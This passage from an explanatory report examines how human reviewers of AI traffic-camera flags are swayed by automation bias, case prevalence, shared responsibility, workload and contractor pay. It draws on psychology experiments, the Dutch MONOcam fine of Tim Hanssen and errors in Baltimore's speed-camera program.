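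*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used a more realistic aid, which was right on 72 of 78 pairs of faces. The experimenters told all 129 participants how accurate it was. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, gave their own answer, saw the aid's answer, and then gave a final one. The aid improved their accuracy at every viewing time, and most at two seconds. When the aid was wrong, however, their accuracy fell at every viewing time, even though they had already given their own answer. Unlike traffic reviewers, participants couldn't look again, because the faces disappeared before they answered.

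### Doctors and judgements of guilt

The largest effects come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

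Experience evidently helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. That is a bad sign for traffic reviewers, who get far less training. But the percentages don't apply directly to traffic review. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may reflect help from the right ones. Choosing among several categories also leaves more room for error than deciding yes or no, and the researchers made the system wrong unusually often.

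Other medical results are less dramatic. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, which implies that they caught most of the errors. The bias has also persisted with newer technology. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, cites a randomised trial in which a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, swayed physicians even when it was wrong.

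In two experiments that Agudo and colleagues reported in 2024, participants judged whether defendants were guilty of various crimes, with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging for themselves. Traffic reviewers also judge guilt, but it would be hard to have them do so before learning the software's answer, because they know that the software found something in every image in their queue.

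### People also reject good advice

People working with an accurate system often do worse than the system would alone, which wouldn't happen if they simply agreed with it. Hua and colleagues describe earlier face-matching experiments in which participants overturned the software's correct decisions, creating new errors. In one experiment the software was right every time, and participants still didn't reach 100%. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reports that people working with AI also tend to do worse than the AI alone across judgement tasks.

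*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* explains that to outperform the software, people would have to correct its errors and defer to it when they themselves are wrong. Part of the problem is that most participants can't reliably tell which situation they are in, so they follow some bad advice and reject some good advice.

Reviewers at Queensland's contractor reject about 95% of the software's flags, so they clearly don't agree with it by default. This is direct evidence from road enforcement, but it doesn't rule out a shifted criterion. A flag could still lead reviewers to approve some doubtful images that they would have rejected without it.

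The size of the effect also depends on the task. Before their main experiment, Hua and colleagues tested a different set of faces and found no statistically significant evidence of the predicted effects, despite a large sample. They suspect that the faces were too easy, leaving little for the aid to improve. A clear photograph of a driver holding a phone to the ear probably also leaves little room for bias, so the risk lies mainly in doubtful images.

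Telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference in a study by Mosier and colleagues. But pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Their sense of responsibility may have made them careful, though careful pilots may also be more inclined to feel responsible. A road agency may therefore achieve little by putting an officer's name on each decision if the officer sees the software as the real decision-maker.

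### Marking the suspected object

Besides flagging a photograph, software can crop it, draw a box around the suspected object, name the offence or display a score. Whether this helps reviewers depends on what makes the image difficult.

A box around an object should help when the object is hard to find, such as a phone held low against a dark door. But it can also draw the reviewer's attention away from the rest of the image. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* discusses an older study of mammograms in which many readers failed to act on abnormalities that the computer hadn't marked, and took the absence of a mark as reassurance when images were ambiguous. A traffic reviewer who looks only inside the box could similarly miss an unbelted passenger.

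If the reviewer's difficulty is recognising the object, marking it is more likely to increase agreement with the flag than accuracy. A box around a hand at the ear doesn't show what the hand is holding, and the word "phone" beside it encourages the reviewer to see a phone. A tight crop can remove evidence of a mistake, such as the driver's phone sitting in its mount. Numerical scores may also bias reviewers. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, a 2026 experiment on software that detects AI-written essays, starts from the premise that a figure such as 87% looks precise and can anchor a teacher's judgement before they assess the essay in detail.

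A box that shows where to look without naming an offence would probably be safer than a labelled one. This is an inference from other tasks, and researchers do not seem to have compared the two on traffic photographs.

### A hand at the head in the Netherlands

The best-known wrong flag in road enforcement involved Tim Hanssen, a Dutch engineer who happened to work on image-recognition software. In November 2023 he received a fine of €380, plus €9 in costs, for holding an electronic device while driving on the A2 motorway the month before. His account, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 860* collects along with press reports, is that he was scratching his head. (Many English-language reports misspell his name as Hansen or Hansenn.)

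The police had used MONOcam, a video camera connected to a laptop. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the software finds each number plate, locates the windscreen above it, and searches the driver's side for hands, mobile devices and phone holders. If it detects a device in a hand, it saves the photographs as a possible offence. Hanssen looked up his photograph and saw his empty hand beside his head. The Mirror's *AI makes huge mistake by fining a driver $400* (2024) describes the image as one that might suggest a phone at first glance but clearly shows no device on closer inspection.

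Hanssen suspected that the software had learned to associate a hand near the head with a phone. The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving* (2024) describes similar behaviour in an experiment of his own, where a program correctly identified a pen in someone's hand but called it a toothbrush when it was near the mouth. His theory about MONOcam is a guess. However, people also use context to interpret unclear objects, so a posture that misled the software could mislead a reviewer too, with or without a flag.

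A person approved the fine, according to The Mirror, but it is less certain how many people checked the photograph. The Algorithm Register mentions review by "an employee", whereas Utrecht University's *How the Dutch police aim to use algorithms responsibly* describes a rule that two officers must check each photograph independently. Neither account is specifically about Hanssen's fine, and the press reports don't establish how long anyone looked at the photograph or whether a second officer knew the first one's answer. Hanssen appealed, and when the story spread in February 2024 he was still waiting for a decision that could take up to 26 weeks.

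Written rules may not show what officers did in practice. For *Values?*, Donatz-Fest (2024) spent more than 120 hours observing the use of MONOcam and found that officers renegotiated the safeguards in its design during everyday work. For example, Utrecht University reports that more than two officers sometimes viewed a photograph. The police improved the system in response to the research. These observations concern safeguards in general and don't show that officers approved wrong flags.

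Hanssen's case fits automation bias well, since an officer who expected a phone could have seen one in the shape of the hand. But an officer who barely looked, or who looked without expecting a phone and misread the image, would have made the same mistake. The case became famous because the fine was wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how many of MONOcam's other fines were wrong. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Dutch newspaper NRC, reports that the system caught 116,000 drivers in 2022 alone.

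To show that the flag caused the error, an investigator would have to give the same photograph to comparable officers with and without the flag and see whether the flag made them more likely to find a phone. Showing that such errors are common would require a sample of approved and rejected images. The police records are of little help. Politie's *Mutatierapport* (2024), a log of one five-hour session on the A2 near Boxtel, records 12,128 passing vehicles and 52 offences, about one for every 233 vehicles, but not how many flags the officers rejected. According to the Algorithm Register, the police delete rejected cases immediately.

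## How the mix of cases shifts the reviewer's threshold

The other photographs in a reviewer's queue affect how readily they approve a doubtful one. A reviewer who has just found offences in most cases will probably accept weaker evidence in the next than one who has found almost none. Psychologists have studied this effect in simulated baggage screening, medical imaging and identity checks, but not in traffic reviewers. If it carries over, it matters in Queensland, where the contractor's reviewers reject most of the photographs they see and the Revenue Office's officers approve most of theirs.

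### Measuring the threshold

Signal detection theory treats a yes-or-no decision as two steps. The reviewer first forms an impression of how strongly the photograph suggests an offence. Real offences tend to make a stronger impression than wrong flags, but the two overlap, since a wallet in shadow can look more like a phone than a phone half hidden by a sleeve. The reviewer then approves the photograph if the impression is stronger than a threshold called the decision criterion.

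As explained earlier, sensitivity (d′) is z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the shares of real offences and of wrong flags that a reviewer approves. The criterion (c) comes from the same two shares:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero means the reviewer leans neither way. A positive c means the reviewer demands more evidence before approving, and a negative c means the reviewer demands less.

Suppose one reviewer approves 90% of real offences and 20% of wrong flags. The z values are 1.28 and −0.84, so d′ is 2.12 and c is −0.22. A second reviewer, who approves 80% of real offences and 10% of wrong flags, has the same d′ but a c of +0.22. The first reviewer approves twice as many wrong flags as the second but rejects half as many real offences.

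A threshold that moves with the mix of cases isn't necessarily a fault. If nearly all the photographs in a queue show offences, a doubtful one probably does too. The best threshold depends on prevalence (P) and on how many times worse it is to approve a wrong flag than to reject a real offence (k). If a reviewer should approve only when the odds of an offence are better than k to one, and the impressions follow two equally wide bell curves, the best criterion is

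c = ln[k × (1 − P) / P] / d′

The table applies this to an imaginary reviewer with a d′ of 2.

| Prevalence | Harm of approving a wrong flag, compared with rejecting an offence | Real offences approved | Wrong flags approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Equal | 32% | 0.7% |
| 80% | Equal | 95% | 38% |
| 80% | Ten times as great | 71% | 7% |

A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible should therefore approve more than a third of the wrong flags in a queue where four cases in five are offences. That is efficient if fining an innocent driver and missing an offence are equally bad, but few people would accept it as a way of deciding whom to fine. An agency that wants to protect innocent drivers has to persuade its reviewers not to approve flags more readily because most of them are correct.

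### Rare targets and common ones

Modern research on how target frequency affects visual search largely began in 2005, when Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people searching pictures for a target miss it more often if it rarely appears. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, has raised the share missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert found that when targets were very common, people more often reported a target that wasn't there.

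In Wolfe and Van Wert's explanation, people have one threshold for how much evidence they need before calling something a target and another for how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and stop looking sooner. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes another account, in which high prevalence moves the starting point of a person's judgement closer to "target" before they have taken in any evidence.

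Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between low prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%). On average, the criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity barely changed. The criterion moved more when the difference in prevalence was larger. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

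The true effect may be smaller than this average. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, though Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Most of the low-prevalence experiments used rates between 2% and 5%, close to the contractor's pass rate in Queensland. The analysis left out high prevalence, so it offers no direct evidence about a queue like the Revenue Office's.

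The evidence that common targets cause false alarms is less consistent. In four experiments with a continuous search task, *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed rare targets more often and responded to them more slowly, but did not raise more false alarms when targets were common. People made only about one to six false alarms per session, so any difference may have been hard to detect.

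### Checking identities

Identity checks are more like the Revenue Office's work. Nearly all travellers carry their own passport, so "match" is usually the correct answer, just as "offence" usually seems to be at the Revenue Office. Accepting an impostor is like approving a wrong flag.

In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. *You shall not pass* reports that people made more errors on whichever type of pair was rarer even with a less extreme mix of 80 to 20, which is close to the Revenue Office's ratio of approvals to rejections.

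Experience doesn't seem to do much to prevent this shift. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, ran three online experiments with about 2,200 people. Some were members of the public, and others said they checked identity documents for a living, as police officers, border officers, security guards or bouncers, for example. Each person judged 100 pairs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were mismatches. People accepted a larger share of the fake documents when fakes were rare, and rejected a larger share of the genuine ones when those were rare. The professionals followed much the same pattern as everyone else.

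In the first two of these experiments, people were also worse at telling matches from mismatches when the mix was uneven in either direction, but in the results that Caruso and colleagues pooled, only the criterion moved. If the loss of ability also occurs in traffic review, asking officers to be stricter would not fully restore their accuracy, because they would also be less able to tell the cases apart.

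These people worked without software. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* added a face-recognition program that was right about every pair. Participants judged each of 160 pairs, including 16 mismatches, first alone and then with the program's answer. One group saw only "match" or "mismatch", and the other saw the program's similarity score. The groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but those who saw only the words were more inclined to answer "match". This bias was already strong in the first 40 pairs, and it affected even the judgements they made before seeing the program's answer.

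A flag without a score is like the bare answer, because borderline and obvious detections look the same to the reviewer. In the experiment, the score made people more cautious about pairs that were hard for the program to classify. But showing a score does not reliably help. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), adding a score to the program's verdict made people more certain of their decisions but did not help them when the program was wrong.

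### Failures to replicate, and the role of feedback

Kokje and colleagues also varied the mix of faces, giving 78 people three blocks of 40 pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatches. People had help from a real program that made three errors per block. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks. The experiment did not establish that people became worse at spotting mismatches when these were rare, though one comparison came close to statistical significance. However, as in other studies, people leaned towards "match" in the 10% and 5% blocks, and hardly at all in the 50% block.

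The lack of an effect on accuracy is weak evidence that the mix is harmless. The uneven blocks contained only four and two mismatches, so the results depended heavily on how hard those few pairs were. Still, two earlier experiments without software also found no significant loss of accuracy. Kokje and colleagues suggest this may be because neither those experiments nor their own told people whether their answers were right, whereas Papesh and Goldinger's did.

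Feedback seems to matter a great deal. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion shifted more when people learned the correct answer after every case. If 95 cases in 100 contain no target, nearly every message confirms that "no" was right, and people learn to expect that answer. Reviewers who never hear about their mistakes can't correct them, but telling officers at the Revenue Office the result of every case might make them even readier to approve, because almost every message would confirm an approval.

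Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In 2018, Levari and colleagues asked people to sort coloured dots, pick out threatening faces and judge whether proposed scientific experiments were unethical. As examples of a category became rarer, people widened the category. When there were fewer threatening faces, for instance, they began to call ambiguous faces threatening. A traffic reviewer who rarely sees a phone might similarly begin to accept wallets and dark sleeves as phones.

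This widening has been hard to reproduce with more realistic images. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, rarity made people stricter when they received feedback. Without feedback, that effect disappeared, and the results showed only a slight, non-significant lean towards a wider category. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also found a strong shift towards strictness with feedback when people had to recognise abnormal blood cells. Caruso and colleagues report that without feedback, neither experts nor novices shifted significantly, and that the same was true in a test where people watched for road hazards. Of these tasks, the hazard test is the closest to traffic in subject, but not the closest to reviewing photographs.

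### Two queues in Queensland

The contractor's reviewers pass about 5% of flags, and the Revenue Office's officers pass about 83%. If these rates roughly reflect the share of flags that show real offences, the contractor's reviewers should tend to reject real offences, while the Revenue Office's officers should tend to approve wrong flags. Nobody has published a test of this on traffic reviewers.

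The prediction for the contractor is the less certain of the two because it depends on how much feedback its reviewers get on the accuracy of their decisions, which the public documents do not show. With regular feedback, they would probably come to reject too many flags and let offenders go. Without it, their threshold might not move, or they might start counting more objects as phones and send more wrong flags to the state.

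The experiments on identity checks suggest that the Revenue Office's officers will lean towards approval. They may seldom hear that a decision was wrong, which could weaken this tendency. But they know that a contractor's reviewer has already approved each case, and when a second officer agrees with the first, the agreement may feel like confirmation even if both are wrong.

Pass rates are only a rough guide to prevalence, because they also depend on the reviewers:

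pass rate = P × H + (1 − P) × F

Strict reviewing makes offences look rarer than they are. If the contractor's reviewers approved 80% of real offences and 1% of wrong flags, a pass rate of 5% would mean that about 5% of the flags showed an offence. If they were much stricter, approving 50% and 0.5%, the same pass rate would mean that about 9% did.

The two queues also differ in difficulty. One of the contractor's reviewers has already accepted every wrong flag that reaches the Revenue Office, so the obvious errors, such as an empty hand in good light, should mostly be gone. The contractor's reviewers also remove blurred images, which should make the officers' work easier. It isn't clear which effect is larger, but an officer could be inclined to approve flags and also face unusually misleading photographs.

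### What a pass rate can hide

Suppose, for illustration, that 25,000 of the 137,000 cases that the Queensland Audit Office counted at the Revenue Office showed no offence, and that officers approved all of the other 112,000. A more lenient threshold at this last stage could lead officers to approve more of the 25,000 wrong flags as well, and each of those approvals would result in a wrong fine.

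| Wrong flags approved | Wrong fines | All fines | Wrong fines as a share of all fines | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 112,500 | 0.4% | 82.1% |
| 10% | 2,500 | 114,500 | 2.2% | 83.6% |
| 25% | 6,250 | 118,250 | 5.3% | 86.3% |

The last row has more than twelve times as many wrong fines as the first, but its pass rate is only about four percentage points higher. A manager who saw the pass rate rise from 82% to 86% could reasonably conclude that the contractor had started sending better cases.

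Even a precise pass rate would not show how often officers approve wrong flags, because nobody knows how many of the cases really showed no offence. If we assume again that officers approved every real offence, the published figures, including the actual total of 114,000 fines, fit a 2% approval rate for wrong flags and a 25% rate exactly. At 2%, about 23,500 wrong flags would have reached officers, and about 470 drivers would have received wrong fines. At 25%, about 30,700 wrong flags would have reached them, and about 7,700 drivers would have received wrong fines.

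The share of correct decisions is not much more informative. In the invented example, an officer who approved every case without looking would be right 82% of the time. An agency has to measure separately how often its reviewers approve wrong flags. To do that, it needs cases with known answers, such as test images it has placed in the queue.

### When the software improves

Better software changes the mix of cases. Suppose a queue contains 1,000 real offences and 19,000 wrong flags, and reviewers approve 1% of the wrong flags, or 190. An update then removes 18,000 of the wrong flags without losing any offences, which raises the share of real offences in the queue from 5% to 50%. The reviewers start to expect offences more often and approve 5% of the wrong flags. Only 1,000 wrong flags remain, so the reviewers approve 50 of them.

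The update has clearly helped drivers as a group, since wrong approvals have fallen by almost three-quarters. But reviewers are now five times as likely to approve a wrong flag, and they would have approved only ten wrong flags if their threshold had stayed the same. The 5% approval rate for wrong flags is invented, and it would have to reach 19% before the update did drivers no good. The shift is therefore a reason to continue measuring reviewers after an update, not a reason to keep bad software.

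The wrong flags that remain after a software update may also be harder for people to recognise. Developers can probably remove the obvious mistakes first, which leaves photographs where another object looks very like a phone. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites evidence that people and face-recognition programs tend to struggle with the same pairs of faces. If that is also true of phones and seatbelts, each improvement would leave reviewers with fewer wrong flags that are harder to spot, while giving them more reason to trust the queue.

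Reviewers may not adjust immediately. In the skin-lesion experiment, people who had received feedback in a low-prevalence block remained stricter in the next block. Traffic reviewers might likewise keep their stricter threshold for a while after an update, then relax it. An agency that checked their decisions only in the first few days could miss the change.

The software's settings can change the mix too. If Queensland's contractor set the software to flag less, its reviewers would see a higher share of real offences and might become more inclined to approve flags. If the contractor set it to flag more, reviewers would have more wrong flags to reject and might miss more of the offences among them.

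## Second reviewers, workload and pay

Agencies often answer doubts about human review by saying that more than one person checks each case. The 2024 assessment for the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads lists "multiple points of human review" among the program's protections, with one reviewer at the contractor and two officers at the Revenue Office. In Victoria, several of the contractor's staff verify images before the police decide, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026).

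Extra reviewers protect drivers, but less than simple arithmetic suggests if they tend to make the same mistakes. Heavy workloads and the way agencies pay contractors can also lead to wrong fines, even when reviewers are paying attention. The experiments on shared checking used simulated cockpits, control rooms and inspection tasks. The evidence on workload and pay comes mostly from road enforcement, especially Baltimore's speed cameras.

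### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two reviewers each approve 10% of wrong flags, and a fine goes out only if both approve. If their mistakes are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely, together they let through 10% × 10%, or 1%, of wrong flags. A third such reviewer would reduce this to 0.1%.

Engineers use the same calculation for backup components. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, point out that people tend to break its central assumption because they know someone else is doing the same job.

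Reviewers can also break it without knowing about each other, since they look at the same photograph. Imagine that 90 wrong flags in every 100 are easy to recognise, and a reviewer approves only 1% of them. The other ten show objects that look very like phones, and a reviewer approves 91% of those. Each reviewer still approves 10% of wrong flags overall. But two reviewers together let through 8.3%, because nearly all their mistakes involve the same ten photographs. In general, the share that gets past both is

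p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of wrong flags that each reviewer approves and r is the correlation between their mistakes. When r is 0 the mistakes are independent, and when r is 1 the second reviewer adds nothing. The table uses invented figures throughout.

| How the reviewers' mistakes overlap | Past one reviewer | Past two | Past three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
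| A fifth of wrong flags are fairly hard (30% approved, against 5% of the rest) | 10% | 2% | 0.55% |
| A tenth are very hard (91% approved, against 1% of the rest) | 10% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Later reviewers always follow the first | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which row is closest to a real program. Officers at Queensland's Revenue Office see extra registration details, which should help them catch some different errors but can't show whether a dark rectangle in a photo is a phone.

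A second reviewer who knows the first decision can catch fewer errors. An officer who would reject nine wrong flags in ten when judging alone might reject only half of those a colleague has already approved. Two such reviewers would let through 5% of wrong flags, rather than the 1% they would let through if each judged alone. This is a realistic concern because, in the face-matching experiment described earlier, labels that supposedly came from a person swayed volunteers as much as labels from a computer.

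Adding a second reviewer can also increase the number of real offences rejected, since either reviewer can reject one. If each approves 90% of real offences and their mistakes are independent, only 81% pass both checks.

### Sharing the responsibility

People often put less effort into a task when others share it, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite Sagan, who studied the guarding of nuclear facilities. Sagan calculated that if each added person made everyone about 15% less reliable, teams of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger teams would eventually do worse.

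*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) describes the experiment most similar to a reviewer approving a wrong flag. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. The task and computer aid were similar to those in the cockpit experiment described earlier. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six events that the aid failed to announce. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

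However, the pairs worked differently from two traffic reviewers. The "pilot" pressed all the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems. A second traffic reviewer usually looks at the photograph in a separate turn and can reject it.

Later experiments measured how much people checked. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey asked 36 people to run a simulated chemical plant, which involved two manual tasks and checking 144 decisions by an automated system. Those who worked alone fully checked 112 decisions on average. Those who believed that a partner was checking the same decisions fully checked 85. In pairs, at least one partner had checked 125 of the decisions, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

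Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two more such experiments. People who shared the checking in pairs, and expected only the team to be evaluated, found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. When they expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. Individual responsibility seems to matter, at least when people have other tasks competing for attention.

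Traffic reviewers mostly do one task, inspecting images. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked. Half the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with its findings marked in red. The robot's marks were correct for the first 240 pictures, but it missed five defects in the last 80.

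Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched about the same amount of each board and spent about the same time on it, roughly 19 seconds per picture at first and 11 by the end. Both said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that students who worked after the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. If that also happens in traffic review, an agency can't rely on viewing times alone to show that a second check was thorough.

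The result is fragile because it depends on five defects and would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test. The robot's marks may also have drawn students' attention away from the rest of the board, whether or not they felt less responsible. The students had to find defects the robot had not marked, whereas a traffic reviewer mainly has to reject the software's mistaken flags.

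Second reviewers look better in more recent work. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, partners could not see each other's answers, and neither partner made less effort than people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for individuals and the 65% expected from two independent searchers.

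In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. They spent about 7.0 seconds per image, while first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds. But people working alone spent 7.6 seconds, not significantly more than the second inspectors. In the final quarter, when the marks stopped appearing, pairs again found far more targets than individuals.

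Cymek also describes earlier work in which second checkers clearly loafed. In one study, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not if the first checker was less reliable. In another, people with several tasks made fewer checks when they could see the results of a reliable partner. Pairs in that study still found more defects than individuals.

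Second reviewers are therefore probably worth having, even if they try less hard than the first. But the pairs in the 2024 experiments did well partly because the two people tended to miss different letters. For the same reason, a second traffic officer should help more with oversights, such as missing a phone mount at the edge of the picture, than with a wallet that looks like a phone to almost everyone.

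### Too little time

A reviewer can concentrate fully and still have too little time to tell a wallet from a phone. This differs from complacency, in which the reviewer could look longer but doesn't. Telling a rushed reviewer to be more careful won't help unless the agency also allows more time.

The 2024 mammogram experiments included mild time pressure. A coloured frame warned participants if they spent more than about nine seconds on an image, though they could keep searching. People working alone missed more than half the targets, though several participants found each one. The experiments had no comparison group without warnings, so it is unclear how many of these misses were due to haste. Cymek also cites interviews with healthcare workers who described neglecting double checks of medicine doses when short of time.

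Quotas can hurry reviewers too. A quota for completed cases leaves less time for every decision, and it may favour approval if rejecting a case takes longer, for example because the reviewer has to give a reason. A quota for approvals directly rewards reviewers for accepting weaker evidence. Neither Queensland nor Victoria appears to have published quotas for individual reviewers.

There also seem to be no published figures on how many seconds reviewers spend on each image, or how many cases each reviewer handles per shift, in any current phone and seatbelt program. The daily totals for Queensland given earlier can't be converted into individual workloads without knowing how many people shared them.

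The closest figure is the "hundreds of incidents" a week that staff in Queensland's camera unit access, according to the 2024 assessment for the state's Department of Transport and Main Roads. The figure comes from a discussion of how to detect misuse of the images, and the unit includes staff who handle letters and enquiries, so it may not reflect a reviewer's workload. If an officer did review 500 cases in a 38-hour week, each would get about four and a half minutes, which is not rushed. The figure does not cover the contractor, where people make about twenty times as many decisions.

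Victoria requires its contractor, Jenoptik, to send verified images to the police within ten business days. This deadline limits how long a case can wait, but not how long a reviewer can look at it. According to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, three of the contractor's 21 performance targets concern speed, and eight concern image quality and the accuracy of decisions.

### Paying for fines

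Payment can influence decisions even when reviewers have plenty of time. If an agency pays a contractor for each fine issued, the contractor earns money from a doubtful case only if it is approved. It can get more wrong flags approved without telling anyone to approve them, by setting a low standard for evidence, hiring too few reviewers, or leaving a faulty camera running.

Such payment lowers the decision criterion. The imaginary reviewer described earlier, with a d′ of 2 and a balanced criterion, approves 16% of wrong flags. If half the flags in the queue are wrong, and the contractor's interests lead the reviewer to treat a lost fine as four times as bad as a wrong approval, that figure rises to 38%.

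A fixed fee removes the reward for approving flags, but the contractor can still profit by cutting labour because it keeps whatever it doesn't spend on careful review. New York City pays its speed-camera contractor a fixed fee of close to $4,000 a month for each mobile camera, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera*. The auditors found that the city had overpaid by $107,483 for cameras that were relocated, inactive or offline. These overpayments waste public money but don't reward the contractor for fining innocent drivers.

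### Baltimore's two-step review

Baltimore's older speed cameras used radar rather than software that recognises phones, but people were still supposed to check each case before a fine went out. Raw Story's *Baltimore man gets speed camera ticket for going 0 mph* (2012) describes a speeding ticket sent to Daniel Doty, whose car was stopped at a red light with its brake lights on. The three-second video supplied as evidence showed that the car was not moving.

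The contractor, Xerox State and Local Solutions, said every citation went through a two-step review. One step required a police officer to swear that the vehicle was travelling at least 12 mph over the limit. A police spokesman would not identify the officer who had reviewed Doty's ticket, but said an officer could review up to 1,200 tickets a day. At that rate, an officer working an eight-hour shift without breaks would have 24 seconds for each ticket.

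Twenty-four seconds is enough to watch a three-second video, so workload may not fully explain the mistake. The number of tickets the officer reviewed that day is unclear. The officer may have been rushed, may have trusted the radar reading or the contractor's check, or may not have watched the video at all. The city later dismissed the ticket, and its solicitor told the ABA Journal that speed cameras occasionally need recalibrating and that large passing vehicles can distort their readings.

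Other drivers besides Doty were ticketed by mistake. According to *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors*, Xerox told a mayoral task force in December 2012 that five cameras had an error rate of 5.2%. The company had stopped using those cameras, which had produced at least 15,000 tickets. Reason's *Manufacturer* reports that Xerox blamed "human error" for obvious false readings getting through review. *Behind the Story*, from the investigative journalists' organisation IRE, describes how Baltimore Sun reporters had uncovered errors with simple arithmetic.

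City officials had put the error rate at a quarter of one percent. In January 2014 the Sun published the results of a confidential audit that the city had commissioned from the consultancy URS. *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates* (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014) reports that URS found an error rate of more than 10% in the system as Xerox ran it in 2012. The city had received the findings in April 2013 and refused the council's requests to release them. *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (CityLab, 2014) adds that the audit classed a further 26% of citations as "questionable".

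Baltimore issued about 700,000 speed-camera tickets, at $40 each, in the 2012 fiscal year. If the audit's 10% error rate held for all of them, drivers received 70,000 wrong fines worth $2.8 million. The mayor objected that URS was not "sufficiently qualified" to test the cameras, according to an editorial in The Washington Times (2014). But Xerox's own error figure for its five faulty cameras was about twenty times the rate the city had claimed for the whole system.

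In February 2011, a local television station found that about 2,000 of Baltimore's red-light camera notices might carry the signature of James Fowler, an officer who had died in a car crash the previous September. *Dead Baltimore Officer 'Signed' Citations* (2011) explains that the signature appeared on a sworn statement that an officer had reviewed the images. Techdirt's *Dead Baltimore Cop Signed and 'Certified' Red Light Camera Tickets* (2011) reports that the police blamed a "computer glitch" and said that officers had reviewed the tickets. The police may have been right, but if a computer could add the wrong officer's signature, drivers could not treat a signature as evidence that the named officer had looked at their case.

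An editorial in The Washington Times (2012) blamed poor quality control on paying contractors for each citation with no matching incentive to be accurate. It pointed to 1,200 tickets issued because someone had set a camera's trigger speed 5 mph too low, and another 3,145 that gave the wrong location. Payment per citation could explain why a contractor neglected such errors, but the public evidence doesn't separate its effect from that of faulty equipment, workload or careless review.

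The city shut the program down. Police Magazine reports that Maryland banned paying speed-camera contractors for each ticket in 2014. Baltimore's cameras returned in 2017 under a $5.4 million contract with another company, and the city's transport department assigned dedicated staff to review violations. On the first day, 962 people received duplicate tickets. The company told reporters that it had added a manual review as an extra quality check and then submitted the file twice, according to the Associated Press' *New speed camera vendor issues $39K in duplicate tickets in Baltimore* (2017). The city cancelled the affected drivers' violations.

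Maryland now also requires an annual public report on local speed-camera programs, which must include how many citations each camera produced and how many the authorities voided as erroneous (Maryland Police Training and Standards Commission, 2025). These figures could reveal a faulty camera much sooner than complaints from individual drivers, but they leave out errors that nobody notices.

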